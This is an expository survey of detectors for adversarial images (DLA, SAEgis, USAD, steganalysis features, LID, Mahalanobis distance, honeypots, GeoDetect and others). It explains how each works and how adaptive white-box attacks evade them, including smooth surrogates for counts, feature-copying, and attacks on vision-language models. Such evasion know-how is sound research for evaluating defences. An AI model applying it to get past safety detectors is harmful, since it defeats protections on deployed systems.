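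Suppose a simplified detector's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting each value up or down at random by 0.031 changes the score by only about 0.017, because most of the shifts cancel out. If the attacker instead matches the direction of each shift to the sign of its weight, the shifts add up and the score changes by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.95. That is about 55 times as much, with shifts of the same size. The detector's training data contains perturbations from an earlier attack, which did not choose its shifts to match this detector's weights.

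Fooling both networks can take only slightly more change to an image than fooling the classifier alone. Metzen and colleagues reasoned that the images that fool both must be a small subset of those that fool the classifier. This is plausible, but the attacker doesn't search at random, and a small subset can still lie close to the original image. Suppose that fooling the classifier takes a change of length a in one direction, and fooling the detector takes a change of length b in a perpendicular direction. Doing both takes a change of length √(a² + b²), which is less than a + b. With a at 2.05, the total reaches the 2.31 in the table when b is about 1.06. Fooling the detector then takes about half as much change as fooling the classifier, but adds only 13% to the total. Real networks are nonlinear, and their gradients often oppose each other, which increases the change needed. But the measured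 increases are about as small as this simple model would suggest.

A detector that reads the classifier's internal features instead of pixels can also be attacked. These features are more informative, but they are computed from the image, so the attacker can change all of them by changing the image. To find the right changes, the attacker can follow the gradient back through the detector and then through the classifier's inner layers.

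### Dense Layer Analysis

Dense Layer Analysis (*DLA*; Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019) tries to detect adversarial images from the activity in a classifier's dense layers, where every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. These layers usually come near the end of an image classifier. The idea came from software testing, where researchers had begun to measure which units of a network a given input activates. Sperl and colleagues suspected that adversarial images produce a distinctive pattern of activity, whichever attack made them.

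The detector joins the outputs of all the dense layers into one list of numbers and passes it to an "alarm model", a second network with six dense layers. Sperl and colleagues recommended training a separate alarm model for each known attack, and they built them for five, including PGD and C&W. The operator decides whether to call in a human expert after one alarm or only when several models raise an alarm. They also trained one model on all the attacks together.

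Sperl and colleagues knew how earlier detectors had failed and ran a white-box test of their detector, DLA, using Carlini and Wagner's loss and published code. They concluded that an adaptive attacker could not easily bypass it. According to Bryniarski and colleagues, this evaluation implied an attack success rate of at most 13% at ε = 0.01. Bryniarski and colleagues then obtained the trained models from Sperl and colleagues and attacked them on CIFAR-10 with random targets.

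Selective descent reached an SR@5 of 83% with ε still at 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps, and 100% at the more usual bound of 0.031. Even when the detector's threshold was so low that it rejected half of all clean images, 86.5% of the attacks at the larger bound succeeded. Bryniarski and colleagues sent their adversarial images to the detector's designers, who confirmed the result.

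The choice of search method made a large difference. Against the same detector and with the same pair of losses, orthogonal descent also reached 100% at the larger bound, but only 37% at the smaller one. The joint attack by Sperl and colleagues was therefore weak evidence of robustness, because nothing showed that it was close to the best available.

### Sparse features in a vision-language model

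Researchers still build detectors on a network's internal features, and some newer ones protect vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. An adversarial image can make such a model describe something that isn't in the picture. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector for these models.

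A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a small number of active units. SAEgis places one inside the vision-language model and trains it to reconstruct the model's own features, using only ordinary images and no attacks. The autoencoder has 32,768 units, of which at most 64 are active for each image token (one of the pieces into which the model divides an image). SAEgis then sets up the detector in three steps.

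1. Run 800 clean and 100 adversarial images through the model. Score each unit on each image by its strongest activation, multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the number of tokens on which it is active.
2. Subtract each unit's average score on clean images from its average on adversarial ones, and keep the 256 units with the largest difference.
3. For a new image, count how many of those 256 units are active on an average token, and reject the image if the count is too high. The threshold is the level that 2% of a separate set of 100 clean images exceed.

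The designers tested SAEgis on a model with about three billion parameters, using three transfer attacks, which make their images on other models. A version that averages the counts from three layers caught 97% of attacks on average when the images and the attack were of the same kind as those used in the setup, and 96% when the images came from a different dataset. When the attack was new, the detection rate fell by 47 percentage points for a version that read only one late layer, but by only one point for the three-layer version. An early layer, which responds to textures and edges, seems to pick up traces that the attacks share.

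The false-positive rate was less stable. When the three-layer version was set up on medical images and then tested on everyday photographs, it caught all 100 adversarial images, but about 82% of the images it flagged were adversarial. So it also flagged 22 of the 100 clean photographs, eleven times the intended rate.

The tests of SAEgis used only oblivious attacks, which ignore the detector, so its results are best compared with the 98% that the MNIST detectors scored in 2017 before anyone attacked them directly. A white-box attack would not be hard to set up. The count of active units has no useful gradient, but an attacker could lower the total activation of the 256 units instead while steering the model's reply. It is not known whether this would work within a small perturbation bound.

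### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector that reads a classifier's features stops working when the classifier is replaced, because the new network's features mean something different. GraphRectify, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, is a way to keep using the same detector after the replacement. It takes features from four stages of the classifier and compresses each set into a list of 128 numbers. The four lists become points in a graph, and more similar lists have stronger links. A graph neural network passes information along the links, and a final network outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. The training data are clean images and adversarial images made by PGD attacks on the classifier.

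When the classifier changes, the graph network and the final network stay the same. Only the compression step and a small correction are new. The correction makes the new lists resemble those the old detector was trained on. To compute it, the system also runs the old classifier on every image, which is the method's main overhead.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify on three image datasets and three changes of classifier. Reusing the old detector without adapting it gave an AUC of 0.30, which is worse than guessing. Training a new detector from scratch gave 0.84, and GraphRectify gave 0.88. GraphRectify's advantage was largest when the new classifier's design was quite different from the old one's. With only 1% of the usual training data, however, training from scratch worked better.

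These figures all come from joint attacks, so they are more informative than results against an oblivious attacker. The attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 85% to 9%, and the detector judged 71% of images correctly at its standard threshold. If the test used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the share of attacks the detector missed and the share of clean images it wrongly flagged add up to 58%. For example, if it wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, it missed 53% of attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not report what share of images fooled both networks.

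The attacks may also not have been as strong as possible. The detector's AUC was 0.84 against a one-step attack but 0.91 against a 100-step attack, so the longer attack produced images that were easier to detect. This may be partly because one-step images fool the classifier less often and differ less from clean ones. But the longer attack may also have taken most of its extra steps after it had already fooled the classifier.

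## Detectors that test statistics of the image

Other detectors compute fixed numerical properties of an image and test whether the values are typical of clean images. The idea is that a perturbation leaves traces in the pixels, even if they are invisible to people. Some detectors work on a single image, while others work only on a batch.

### The last principal components

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are 784 components. The first component is the pattern of pixel changes along which the training images differ most. Each later component is the pattern along which they differ most at right angles to all earlier ones. An image's coefficient on a component measures how much of that pattern it contains.

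Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images have unusually large coefficients on the last principal components, where clean images hardly vary. Their detector whitens the image by dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation among the training images. Its score is the variance of the last whitened coefficients, from the 700th onward on MNIST and the 2,500th onward on CIFAR-10. Against a one-step attack, the AUC was 100% on both datasets, and on MNIST the score of every adversarial image was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. Against an attack with many small steps, the AUC was 100% on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10.

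Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. They searched for adversarial images using a penalty that rose without limit as the detector's score approached one standard deviation from the average for clean images. The search found no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of images on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the MNIST result and traced it to an artifact of the dataset. MNIST digits are centered, so the pixels near the border are almost always zero. The last components consist mostly of these border pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. Whitening divides by the standard deviation, which is almost zero for these components, so even a trace of gray near the border produces a very large coefficient. Typical attacks leave such traces because they don't treat border pixels differently from other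 pixels. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean images and C&W examples.

That last finding and the AUC of 93% come from tests on different attacks, so they don't necessarily conflict. Hendrycks and Gimpel used attacks that take steps of a fixed size, while the C&W attack looks for the nearest adversarial image and so probably changes the image's statistics less.

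A white-box attacker can evade the detector by changing only the first k components, which leaves the later coefficients, and therefore the score, the same as in the clean image. To test whether this restriction makes an attack much harder, Carlini and Wagner attacked classifiers that use only an image's first components. For a simple network without convolutional layers, keeping 25 of the 784 components nearly tripled the distortion an attacker needed. But that network was still easier to fool than a convolutional network with no defense, and discarding the later components did not make a convolutional network any more robust.

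*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) revived the idea with a more general argument. If clean images have variance λ along some component, a perturbation independent of the image adds its own variance, s². When s² is 0.01, the total variance rises by 1% if λ is 1, but becomes 101 times as large if λ is 0.0001. The last components have the smallest λ, so they should reveal an attack best. This works against an attacker who ignores the detector, but an attacker who does not perturb those components makes s² zero there.

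### Comparing two sets of images

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, which proposed the extra class for adversarial images, also tried an easier task. The detector receives one set of images known to be clean and a second set that is either all clean or all adversarial, and must decide which it is. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity within each set to the average similarity between them:

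MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are random images from the first set, b and b′ are random images from the second, and k measures similarity. A common choice for k is exp(−‖a − b‖²/h²), where h sets the distance scale. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. If both sets come from the same source, the three averages should be about equal, so the total should be about zero. If the average similarity is 0.5 within each set but 0.4 between them, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2.

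A permutation test sets the threshold. It pools the two sets of images, splits them at random into two new sets, and recomputes the MMD, repeating this many times. If the original MMD is higher than 95% of the recomputed values, the test classifies the sets as different. This keeps the false-positive rate at about 5% without assumptions about what the images look like.

Grosse and colleagues reported that the test detected adversarial examples confidently even in small sets. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, reports that it needs 50 to 100 images for each attack and class. But when Carlini and Wagner tried the test on C&W examples, it did not detect them, even though they had not adapted the attack to evade it. The test failed with sets of 100 images on MNIST and with the entire CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. This is probably because the C&W attack changes an image very little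 compared with the difference between two unrelated photographs, so the average similarities barely change.

Detection rates for batches and for single images are not comparable, because a weak signal can add up over a batch. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and an attack raises the average by half a standard deviation. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector that judges images one at a time catches only 13% of the adversarial ones, while a detector that averages the scores of 50 adversarial images catches 97% of such batches. However, the batch detector needs a full batch and doesn't identify which images are adversarial, so it is more useful for monitoring a stream of queries than for deciding whether to trust a particular label.

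### USAD

Later batch tests compare the classifier's features instead of the pixels. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduced SAMMD, a version of MMD that does this. *USAD* (June 2026) uses features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and replaces MMD with a combination of two other measures.

- **Spread:** the detector computes how dissimilar the features of two images in the batch are on average, and compares this with the same figure for clean images.
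- **Response to noise:** the detector adds faint random noise to each image 200 times and records how the features vary. It then uses the MMD formula to compare these patterns of variation with those of clean images.

The detector weights the two measures so that it doesn't count the same evidence twice, and sets its threshold with a permutation test. On CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks at an ε of 4/255, it flagged every batch of 10 adversarial images, while SAMMD flagged 29%.

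The main joint attack on USAD reduced the share of flagged batches only from 100% to 82% for batches of 10, and had no effect on batches of 30 or more. But the attack took only five steps of size ε/5, so it could move a total distance of only ε, which left it little room to change direction.

A joint C&W attack with 200 steps did much better. USAD flagged only 45% of batches of 50, and a recent detector that judges single images caught none of the adversarial examples made to evade it. USAD's drop may be partly due to the small changes, which had a mean L2 distortion of 0.072. Even when a C&W attack was not designed to evade the detector, USAD flagged only 53% of batches of 50 at a bound of 1/255. But the 200-step attack used fixed weights for its losses, so a better-tuned attack might have evaded the detector more often.

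An attacker can also hide a few adversarial images among clean ones. When 10% of the images in a batch were adversarial, with ε at 8/255, USAD flagged 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. When only 2% were adversarial, it flagged 5% and 11%, compared with the 5% expected for clean batches. According to the analysis in *USAD*, halving the adversarial share requires about four times as many images for the same error rate. The error rate depends on the number of images through nm/(n + m), where n is the number of clean reference images and m is the size of the batch. With 100 reference images, this is 33 for a batch of 50 but only 91 for a batch of 1,000, so collecting more queries soon adds little.

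The test can flag a batch for any difference from the reference images, not only for an attack. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of ordinary photographs from the same ten classes, its two measures, used separately, flagged 8% and 10% of clean batches instead of the intended 5%.

### Differences between neighboring pixels

Steganography hides a message in an image by slightly changing its pixel values, and steganalysis looks for signs of such changes. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses steganalysis techniques to detect adversarial images one at a time. Neighboring pixels in a natural photograph are related in regular ways, and both hidden messages and adversarial changes disturb those relationships.

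1. Subtract from each pixel value the value of its neighbor. For the rightward direction, the difference is Aᵢ,ⱼ = Xᵢ,ⱼ − Xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁, where X is the image. Do the same in the seven other directions.
2. For differences between −3 and 3, estimate how often each one follows another. This gives a transition matrix with entries M(x, y) = Pr(the next difference is x, given that this one is y). The full detector conditions on the two previous differences, which gives 7³ = 343 probabilities for each direction.
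3. Average the four horizontal and vertical matrices, and separately the four diagonal ones. This leaves 2 × 343 = 686 features.
4. Give these features to an ensemble of simple linear classifiers, trained on clean and adversarial images.

Suppose a row of pixels has brightness values of 100, 101, 101, 103 and 102. Subtracting from each value the one that follows it gives differences of −1, 0, −2 and 1, so the transitions are −1 to 0, 0 to −2, and −2 to 1. If an attack raises the middle pixel's brightness by one, the differences become −1, −1, −1 and 1, and all three transitions change. Small images contain too few transitions for reliable estimates, so Liu and colleagues tested the detector on ImageNet.

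They also used the classifier's gradients to estimate which pixels an attack was likely to change, and gave those pixels more weight. A richer version of the detector, the Spatial Rich Model, predicts each pixel from its neighbors in 45 ways and produces 34,671 features.

Liu and colleagues argued that a joint attack could not be applied directly, because their detector is not a neural network. The transition matrix does hinder gradient methods, because it counts rounded differences and so has no usable gradient.

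Bryniarski and colleagues solved this by giving the count a slope. An ordinary count adds 1 wherever a difference of y is followed by a difference of x. Their version adds the value of the second difference divided by x. For x = 2, a difference of exactly 2 still adds 1, but a difference of 2.1 adds 1.05, so the search has a direction to move in. Dividing each count by the total for its y turns the counts back into probabilities. The published formula divides by zero when x is 0, so the attack presumably handles that case separately.

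They then attacked the detector on ImageNet with orthogonal descent. The best attack by the detector's designers had succeeded less than 3% of the time. The new attack reached an SR@5 of 98.8% with ε at 0.01, and 100% at 0.031. Even with a threshold that rejected half of all clean images, it succeeded 54% of the time at the smaller ε and 62% at the larger. It was hard to push an image's score below that of the clean original, so the detector did about as well as guessing.

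Bryniarski and colleagues attacked their own reimplementation of the detector because the original Matlab code was hard to use. They replaced the ensemble of linear classifiers with a three-layer neural network, and their formulas count pairs of differences, whereas the original used triples. They didn't test the Spatial Rich Model because they judged that its extra complexity brings only a marginal benefit. The attack shows that transition probabilities don't reliably reveal an adversarial image, since an attacker can control them through the pixels. It doesn't establish that the same images would have fooled the original ensemble, or that the Spatial Rich Model's 34,671 features would be as easy to control.

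### Combining many image features

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses 51 properties of the image. Nine describe how its content divides between coarse patterns and fine detail, 39 describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness, two measure edges and texture, and the last is an MMD score relative to a set of normal images. A small classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters uses these properties to label the image as clean or adversarial. The detector needs no access to the network it protects.

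A version built on 100 decision trees was at least 99.5% accurate on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images when it was trained and tested on the same attack. When the two attacks differed, accuracy ranged from 86% to 99.6%, depending on the classifier and the pair of attacks. Yang and colleagues also tested the detector on images designed to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. The detector was 87% accurate when ε was 16/255, twice the usual bound, and 98% accurate when the attack had no bound.

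None of these attacks were designed to evade the detector, so the results do not show how well it would detect a joint attack. One version of the detector's classifier is a small neural network, which has a usable gradient, and many of the 51 features vary smoothly with the pixels. Some features count directions or edges, and an attacker would need a smooth substitute for those, as with the steganalysis detector.

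Yang and colleagues also argue mathematically that adversarial images are separable from clean ones. They prove that the squared distance between an image's features before and after an attack is at least δ₁² + δ₂², where δ₁ is the change in the amount of fine detail and δ₂ is the change in how varied the brightness changes are. This bound holds for any alteration, because both quantities are among the 51 features, but the proof doesn't rule out both being zero. A second theorem states that if the features move far enough, a linear classifier can separate the altered image from the original. The proof builds that classifier from a single pair of images, so it doesn't show that one classifier would work for all of them. The theorem also doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps the features close to their original values.

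## Detectors that measure distance in the network's features

Carlini and Wagner concluded in 2017 that detectors working on raw pixel values were too simple to succeed. A network's inner layers turn pixels into more meaningful features, so those layers may be a better place to look for signs of an attack. A trained classifier gives images of the same class similar features, so photographs of trucks form one cluster and photographs of airplanes form another. If an attack makes the classifier label a truck "airplane", the image's features may still lie at the edge of the airplane cluster or outside it.

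Feature-distance detectors look for images like this. The distance comes from a fixed formula, so there is no second neural network to fool.

### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues proposed kernel density as a detector in 2017. It measures how closely training images with the same label surround an image in feature space:

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖f(x) − f(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over every s in Xₜ.

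Here t is the label the classifier gives image x, Xₜ is the set of training images with that label, and f(x) stands for the features in the last hidden layer. σ determines how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. The detector rejects an image if K(x) is below a threshold.

In Carlini and Wagner's paper, this formula is missing its minus sign, which reverses its meaning. Suppose three training images are at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from x, and σ is 1. The correct formula gives contributions of 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, for an average of 0.39. Without the minus sign, the contributions are 1.3, 2.7 and 54.6, so the farthest training image counts most, and an image far from all the training data gets the highest density.

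The detector caught C&W examples on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 when the attacker ignored it. Carlini and Wagner compared each CIFAR-10 image with the closest adversarial example they could find, and 80% of the time the adversarial example had the higher density. In those cases, any threshold that rejects the altered image also rejects the original. This can happen because the formula compares the two images with different training images. A photograph of an unusual truck may lie far from most other trucks, while its altered copy, now labeled "airplane", lies close to many airplanes.

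On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner used the two-phase joint attack described earlier, which penalizes an image if its density is below the median for training images. The attack evaded the detector, but the mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the changes. They called kernel density the most effective defense on MNIST. They explained this by saying that it amounts to a nearest-neighbor classifier applied to a network's features, and earlier work had found that a very similar method made MNIST classifiers harder to fool. Keeping the training data secret would not have helped much, since the attack works with 5% of it.

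### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Kernel density depends on how close an image's neighbors are, but two images can have the same density and very different surroundings. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a measure of how many independent directions the data spread out in around a point. In a plane, doubling a circle's radius multiplies its area by 2². In three dimensions, doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume by 2³. The exponent is the dimension. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies the same idea to data, replacing the volume with F(r), the probability that another image's features lie within a distance r of those of x:

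LID(x) = the limit of r · F′(r) / F(r) as r approaches 0.

If F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, the result is m. A detector has only a sample of images, so it estimates LID from the distances r₁, …, rₖ to the k nearest ones:

LID(x) ≈ −( (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) )⁻¹.

If the four nearest neighbors lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID estimate is 1.7. If they lie at 3.2, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is 9.8. Neighbors at nearly equal distances suggest a high dimension, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. Ma and colleagues describe two points that each have 50 neighbors, the same average distance to the nearest ones and the same kernel density of 0.92, but LID estimates of 1.53 and 4.36.

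Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) for two reasons. First, clean images seem to occupy thin, low-dimensional regions, and an attack can change every pixel value, so it probably pushes the image out of its region. Second, the image's neighbors are then likely to come from several regions, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

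Their detector estimates LID at every layer of the classifier, using a random sample of 100 clean training images. Logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of the estimates into a probability that the image is adversarial. The detector's training data include images with random noise as large as the adversarial changes, labeled as harmless, so that it learns not to flag ordinary noise. Against the C&W attack, its AUC was 99.2% on MNIST and 98.9% on CIFAR-10.

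Ma and colleagues also tried a joint attack that added a penalty for high LID to the C&W loss. When the detector used only the layer before the softmax, the attack failed on every MNIST image and on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images. When the detector used every layer, it caught all the attacks. They concluded that targeting LID did not make detection harder, but wrote that their main goal was to study adversarial examples, not to build a defense.

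Athalye and colleagues argued that the attack failed because its search got stuck. The C&W attack has no limit on distortion, so it should always be able to succeed. The LID estimate depends on an image's nearest neighbors, but its gradient takes into account only the current ones. Those neighbors change as the attack changes the image, so the gradient doesn't point toward an image with low LID.

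They then found that an attacker can ignore the detector and attack only the classifier, using high-confidence examples that go well past the decision boundary (a large κ in the C&W attack). With ε at 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images and 98% of the clean ones. Their summary table instead gives 5% accuracy at ε = 0.031, which is odd because a larger bound should help the attacker. Either way, the detector provides almost no protection.

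The detector's training data had included only low-confidence C&W examples, so an obvious remedy is to add high-confidence ones. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tried this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. The table gives the share of C&W attacks on CIFAR-10 that the detector caught.

| κ of the attack | Detector trained on the same κ | Detector trained on a mixture of all five |
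|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 43% | 43% |
| 30 | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 40% | 42% |

Even a detector trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on missed more than half of the examples once κ reached 20. Training on a mixture didn't improve detection of those examples, and it halved the detection rate for low-confidence ones. At a κ of 40, the AUC was still 83%, although the detector missed 60% of attacks.

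An attack can also evade the detector without high confidence. Lu and colleagues tested a variant of the C&W attack that adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. With κ at 0, a detector trained on one version of this attack caught only 43% of its images. Pushing images far past the boundary doesn't always evade detection, either. One attack in Ma and colleagues' tests always took 50 steps, which probably carried most images well past the boundary, yet the detector's AUC against it on CIFAR-10 was 99.8%. LID therefore seems to detect traits of particular attacks rather than a property that all adversarial images share.

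### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, wanted one score that would detect both adversarial images and images unlike anything in the training data. They summarize the training images by the mean features μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. The score is

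M(x) = max over c of −( f(x) − μ_c )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( f(x) − μ_c ).

This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, so a low M(x) is suspicious. The distance accounts for how much each feature usually varies. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A shift of 2 in the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance, while a shift of 2 in the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16. Either shift would add 4 to the squared Euclidean distance.

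The choice of formula comes from a link with the softmax classifier. Suppose the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ. The logarithm of the density for class c is then, apart from a constant,

−½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare classes. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is also how a classifier's last layer computes a logit. From this, Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of an ordinary classifier might be roughly Gaussian. The shared form doesn't prove this, because other distributions can produce the same kind of logits. But when they labeled CIFAR-10 images by the nearest class mean, using Mahalanobis distance, they got 94.1% accuracy, slightly above the original classifier's 93.6%.

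Softmax only compares the classes with one another, so an image that is far from all of them can still receive a confident label. The Mahalanobis score keeps the term that cancels in softmax, which is a reason to expect a distance to help.

The full detector computes M at several layers and combines the scores with logistic regression. Before computing each score, it changes the image slightly in the direction that raises M. Lee and colleagues found that this separates clean images from abnormal ones more clearly. Against C&W examples on CIFAR-10, the detector reached an AUC of 95.8% with a ResNet. On the same images, LID reached 82.2%, and kernel density combined with the classifier's highest probability reached 55.9%. The Mahalanobis detector still reached 93.9% when the only attacks in its training data were one-step attacks.

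These rankings depend a lot on the setup. Ma and colleagues had reported a CIFAR-10 AUC of 98.9% for LID and 91.4% for kernel density alone, using a less accurate classifier. The kernel density figure also seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's finding that adversarial images usually have the higher density, possibly because Ma and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the density, which can learn to reject unusually high values, whereas Carlini and Wagner's version rejects only low ones.

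### The "garbage" test

Lee and colleagues tested their detector against a white-box attacker by searching for an image x with the smallest possible distance to a target class:

minimize ( f(x) − μ_c )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( f(x) − μ_c ).

Lee and colleagues ran this attack once against the last hidden layer alone and once against all the layers the detector uses. The resulting images looked like random noise, and they called them "garbage". The classifier gave these images the target label, but the detector still distinguished them from real CIFAR-10 images, and did so better than the other detectors in the comparison. They concluded that their method was robust to such attacks.

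This test is weak evidence about adversarial examples, because the search had no perturbation bound and its result did not have to resemble a photograph. A bounded attack starts from a real image, which already has typical features and passes the detector, and must change the label without making the features unusual. The garbage search had to give noise typical features. Its failure doesn't imply that an attacker would fail to change a photograph's label within an ε of 8/255.

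In a July 2026 test, detection by Mahalanobis distance fell from 100% to 0%. The test used large input changes that left the model's label the same. It is evidence that the distance can miss large changes, but not that a small, bounded change can both fool the classifier and pass the detector.

### Why feature distance is easy to optimize

Still, there are good reasons to expect a joint attack on these detectors to work. Kernel density and Mahalanobis distance are smooth functions of the features. The gradient of the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2Σ⁻¹(f(x) − μ_c), and a small enough step against it always lowers the distance. The attacker can carry this gradient back through the network to the pixels, just as in an attack on the classifier. The attacker also has many more pixel values to adjust than features to control, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the last hidden layer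 of Lee and colleagues' ResNet has 512 features.

Fooling the classifier and fooling the detector are often nearly the same task. A detector of this kind accepts an image if its features resemble those of training images from some class. If an attacker moves the features of a cat image toward those of the average dog, the classifier becomes more likely to label the image "dog", and once the features are close enough, the detector accepts it too. Lee and colleagues made their garbage images by lowering only the distance to the target class, without also optimizing the classifier's output, and the classifier still gave the images the target label.

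An attacker can also copy the features of a real photograph. Suppose the attacker changes a cat image until its last-layer features equal those of a dog photograph. The classifier computes its logits from those features, so it labels the image "dog". A detector that uses only the same features must give the two images the same score, whatever its formula. This would avoid the problem with LID's gradient, because the attacker only has to reduce the distance to that photograph's features and doesn't have to predict how the set of nearest neighbors will change.

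A detector that reads several layers is harder to attack. The earliest features are close to the pixels, so copying those of a dog photograph exactly would mean turning the cat image into that photograph. But the Mahalanobis detector doesn't require all layers to agree on a class. At each layer it measures the distance to the nearest class, so the early features can stay typical of cats while the last ones become typical of dogs. The garbage test did not address the empirical question of whether an attacker can keep the features typical at every layer in between while changing the image only within a small bound.

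### Inner-layer principal components and honeypots

Li and Li proposed a detector in 2016 that applies principal component analysis to a network's convolutional layers. At each layer, a linear classifier uses the components to label the image clean or adversarial, and the detector accepts the image only if every classifier labels it clean. On ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial images made with an older attack, with no false positives. Carlini and Wagner trained and tested the detector on C&W examples instead. On MNIST, the first classifier then caught 62% of adversarial images but also rejected 37% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and rejected 40% of clean images.

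False positives add up quickly because the detector rejects an image if any one of its classifiers does. If five classifiers each rejected 37% of clean images independently, together they would reject 90%. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the whole detector rejected 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

The honeypot defense measures how similar an image's features are to those produced by a planted pattern, rather than how far they are from those of clean images. The defender adds patterns of small squares to some training images so that the classifier learns to associate each pattern with a particular label. This creates a shortcut that a gradient-based attack is likely to follow. A pattern's signature S is the average of the features of images containing it, and the detector flags an image if the cosine similarity between its features and S is above a threshold. The detector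 leaves out a random selection of the network's units when it computes the signature and the cosine similarity.

The trap catches simple attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues found that a one-step attack lowered the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 6%, but the detector's AUC was 99.4%. The designers had reported a 2% success rate for the best attack they tried, but with the same bound of 0.01, orthogonal descent reached an SR@5 of 100% and selective descent reached 99.8%. The designers confirmed that the new adversarial images evaded their detector. The shortcut is only one of many ways to change a label, and an attacker who knows the signature can include the cosine similarity in the search to avoid images that match it.

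### GradID and GeoDetect

Researchers continue to propose detectors based on the same measures. *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of gradients instead of features. For each image, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters of the classifier's last layer, which describes how training on that image would change those parameters. Razmjoo and colleagues expect the gradients of adversarial images to vary in fewer directions than those of clean images, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues expected for features.

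GradID collects the gradients of a reference set of clean images, adds the gradient of the image being tested, and estimates the dimension of the enlarged set. It rejects the image if the estimate is below the 10th or above the 90th percentile for clean images. Its detection rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 92.7% to 100% across five attacks, including 100% for C&W examples with a κ of 2. On COCO, a set of larger photographs, it ranged from 85.4% to 95.3%.

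These rates are less impressive than they look. The percentile thresholds imply that GradID also rejects about 20% of clean images. More seriously, the published procedure computes the loss with the image's correct label, which a deployed detector doesn't have. The slope of this loss can be about a hundred times larger when the classifier is confidently wrong, so using the correct label reveals much about whether the image is adversarial. Using the predicted label instead would remove this advantage, because the loss for a confident wrong prediction is small. Razmjoo and colleagues also acknowledge "a primary focus on non-adaptive attacks".

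*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) applies the older measures to vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to give an image and its caption similar features. It can use LID, kernel density, Mahalanobis distance or the average distance to an image's k nearest neighbors (k-NN). In many tests against attacks that ignored the detector, its AUC was close to 100%.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also prove that, on average, adversarial images lie farther than clean ones from a random clean image. The proof assumes that clean features stay within a distance α of some surface and that adversarial features are more than 3α away from it. They justify the second assumption by modeling an attacker who pushes the features as far as possible from the distribution of clean ones. An attacker trying to evade GeoDetect would push them toward that distribution, so the theorem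 doesn't cover the most important case.

They tested a joint attack, which subtracts 0.1 times the detector's distance or LID score from the attack's main objective. The attacker knew the method but used a different sample of clean reference images than the detector did. The table gives the AUC before and after adding this term, when attacks alter only the images in Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs.

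| Model | k-NN, ordinary attack | k-NN, joint attack | LID, ordinary attack | LID, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional) | 99.99% | 67.8% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 100% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| ALBEF | 99.8% | 51.4% | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| TCL | 96.1% | 51.3% | 90.9% | 77.2% |
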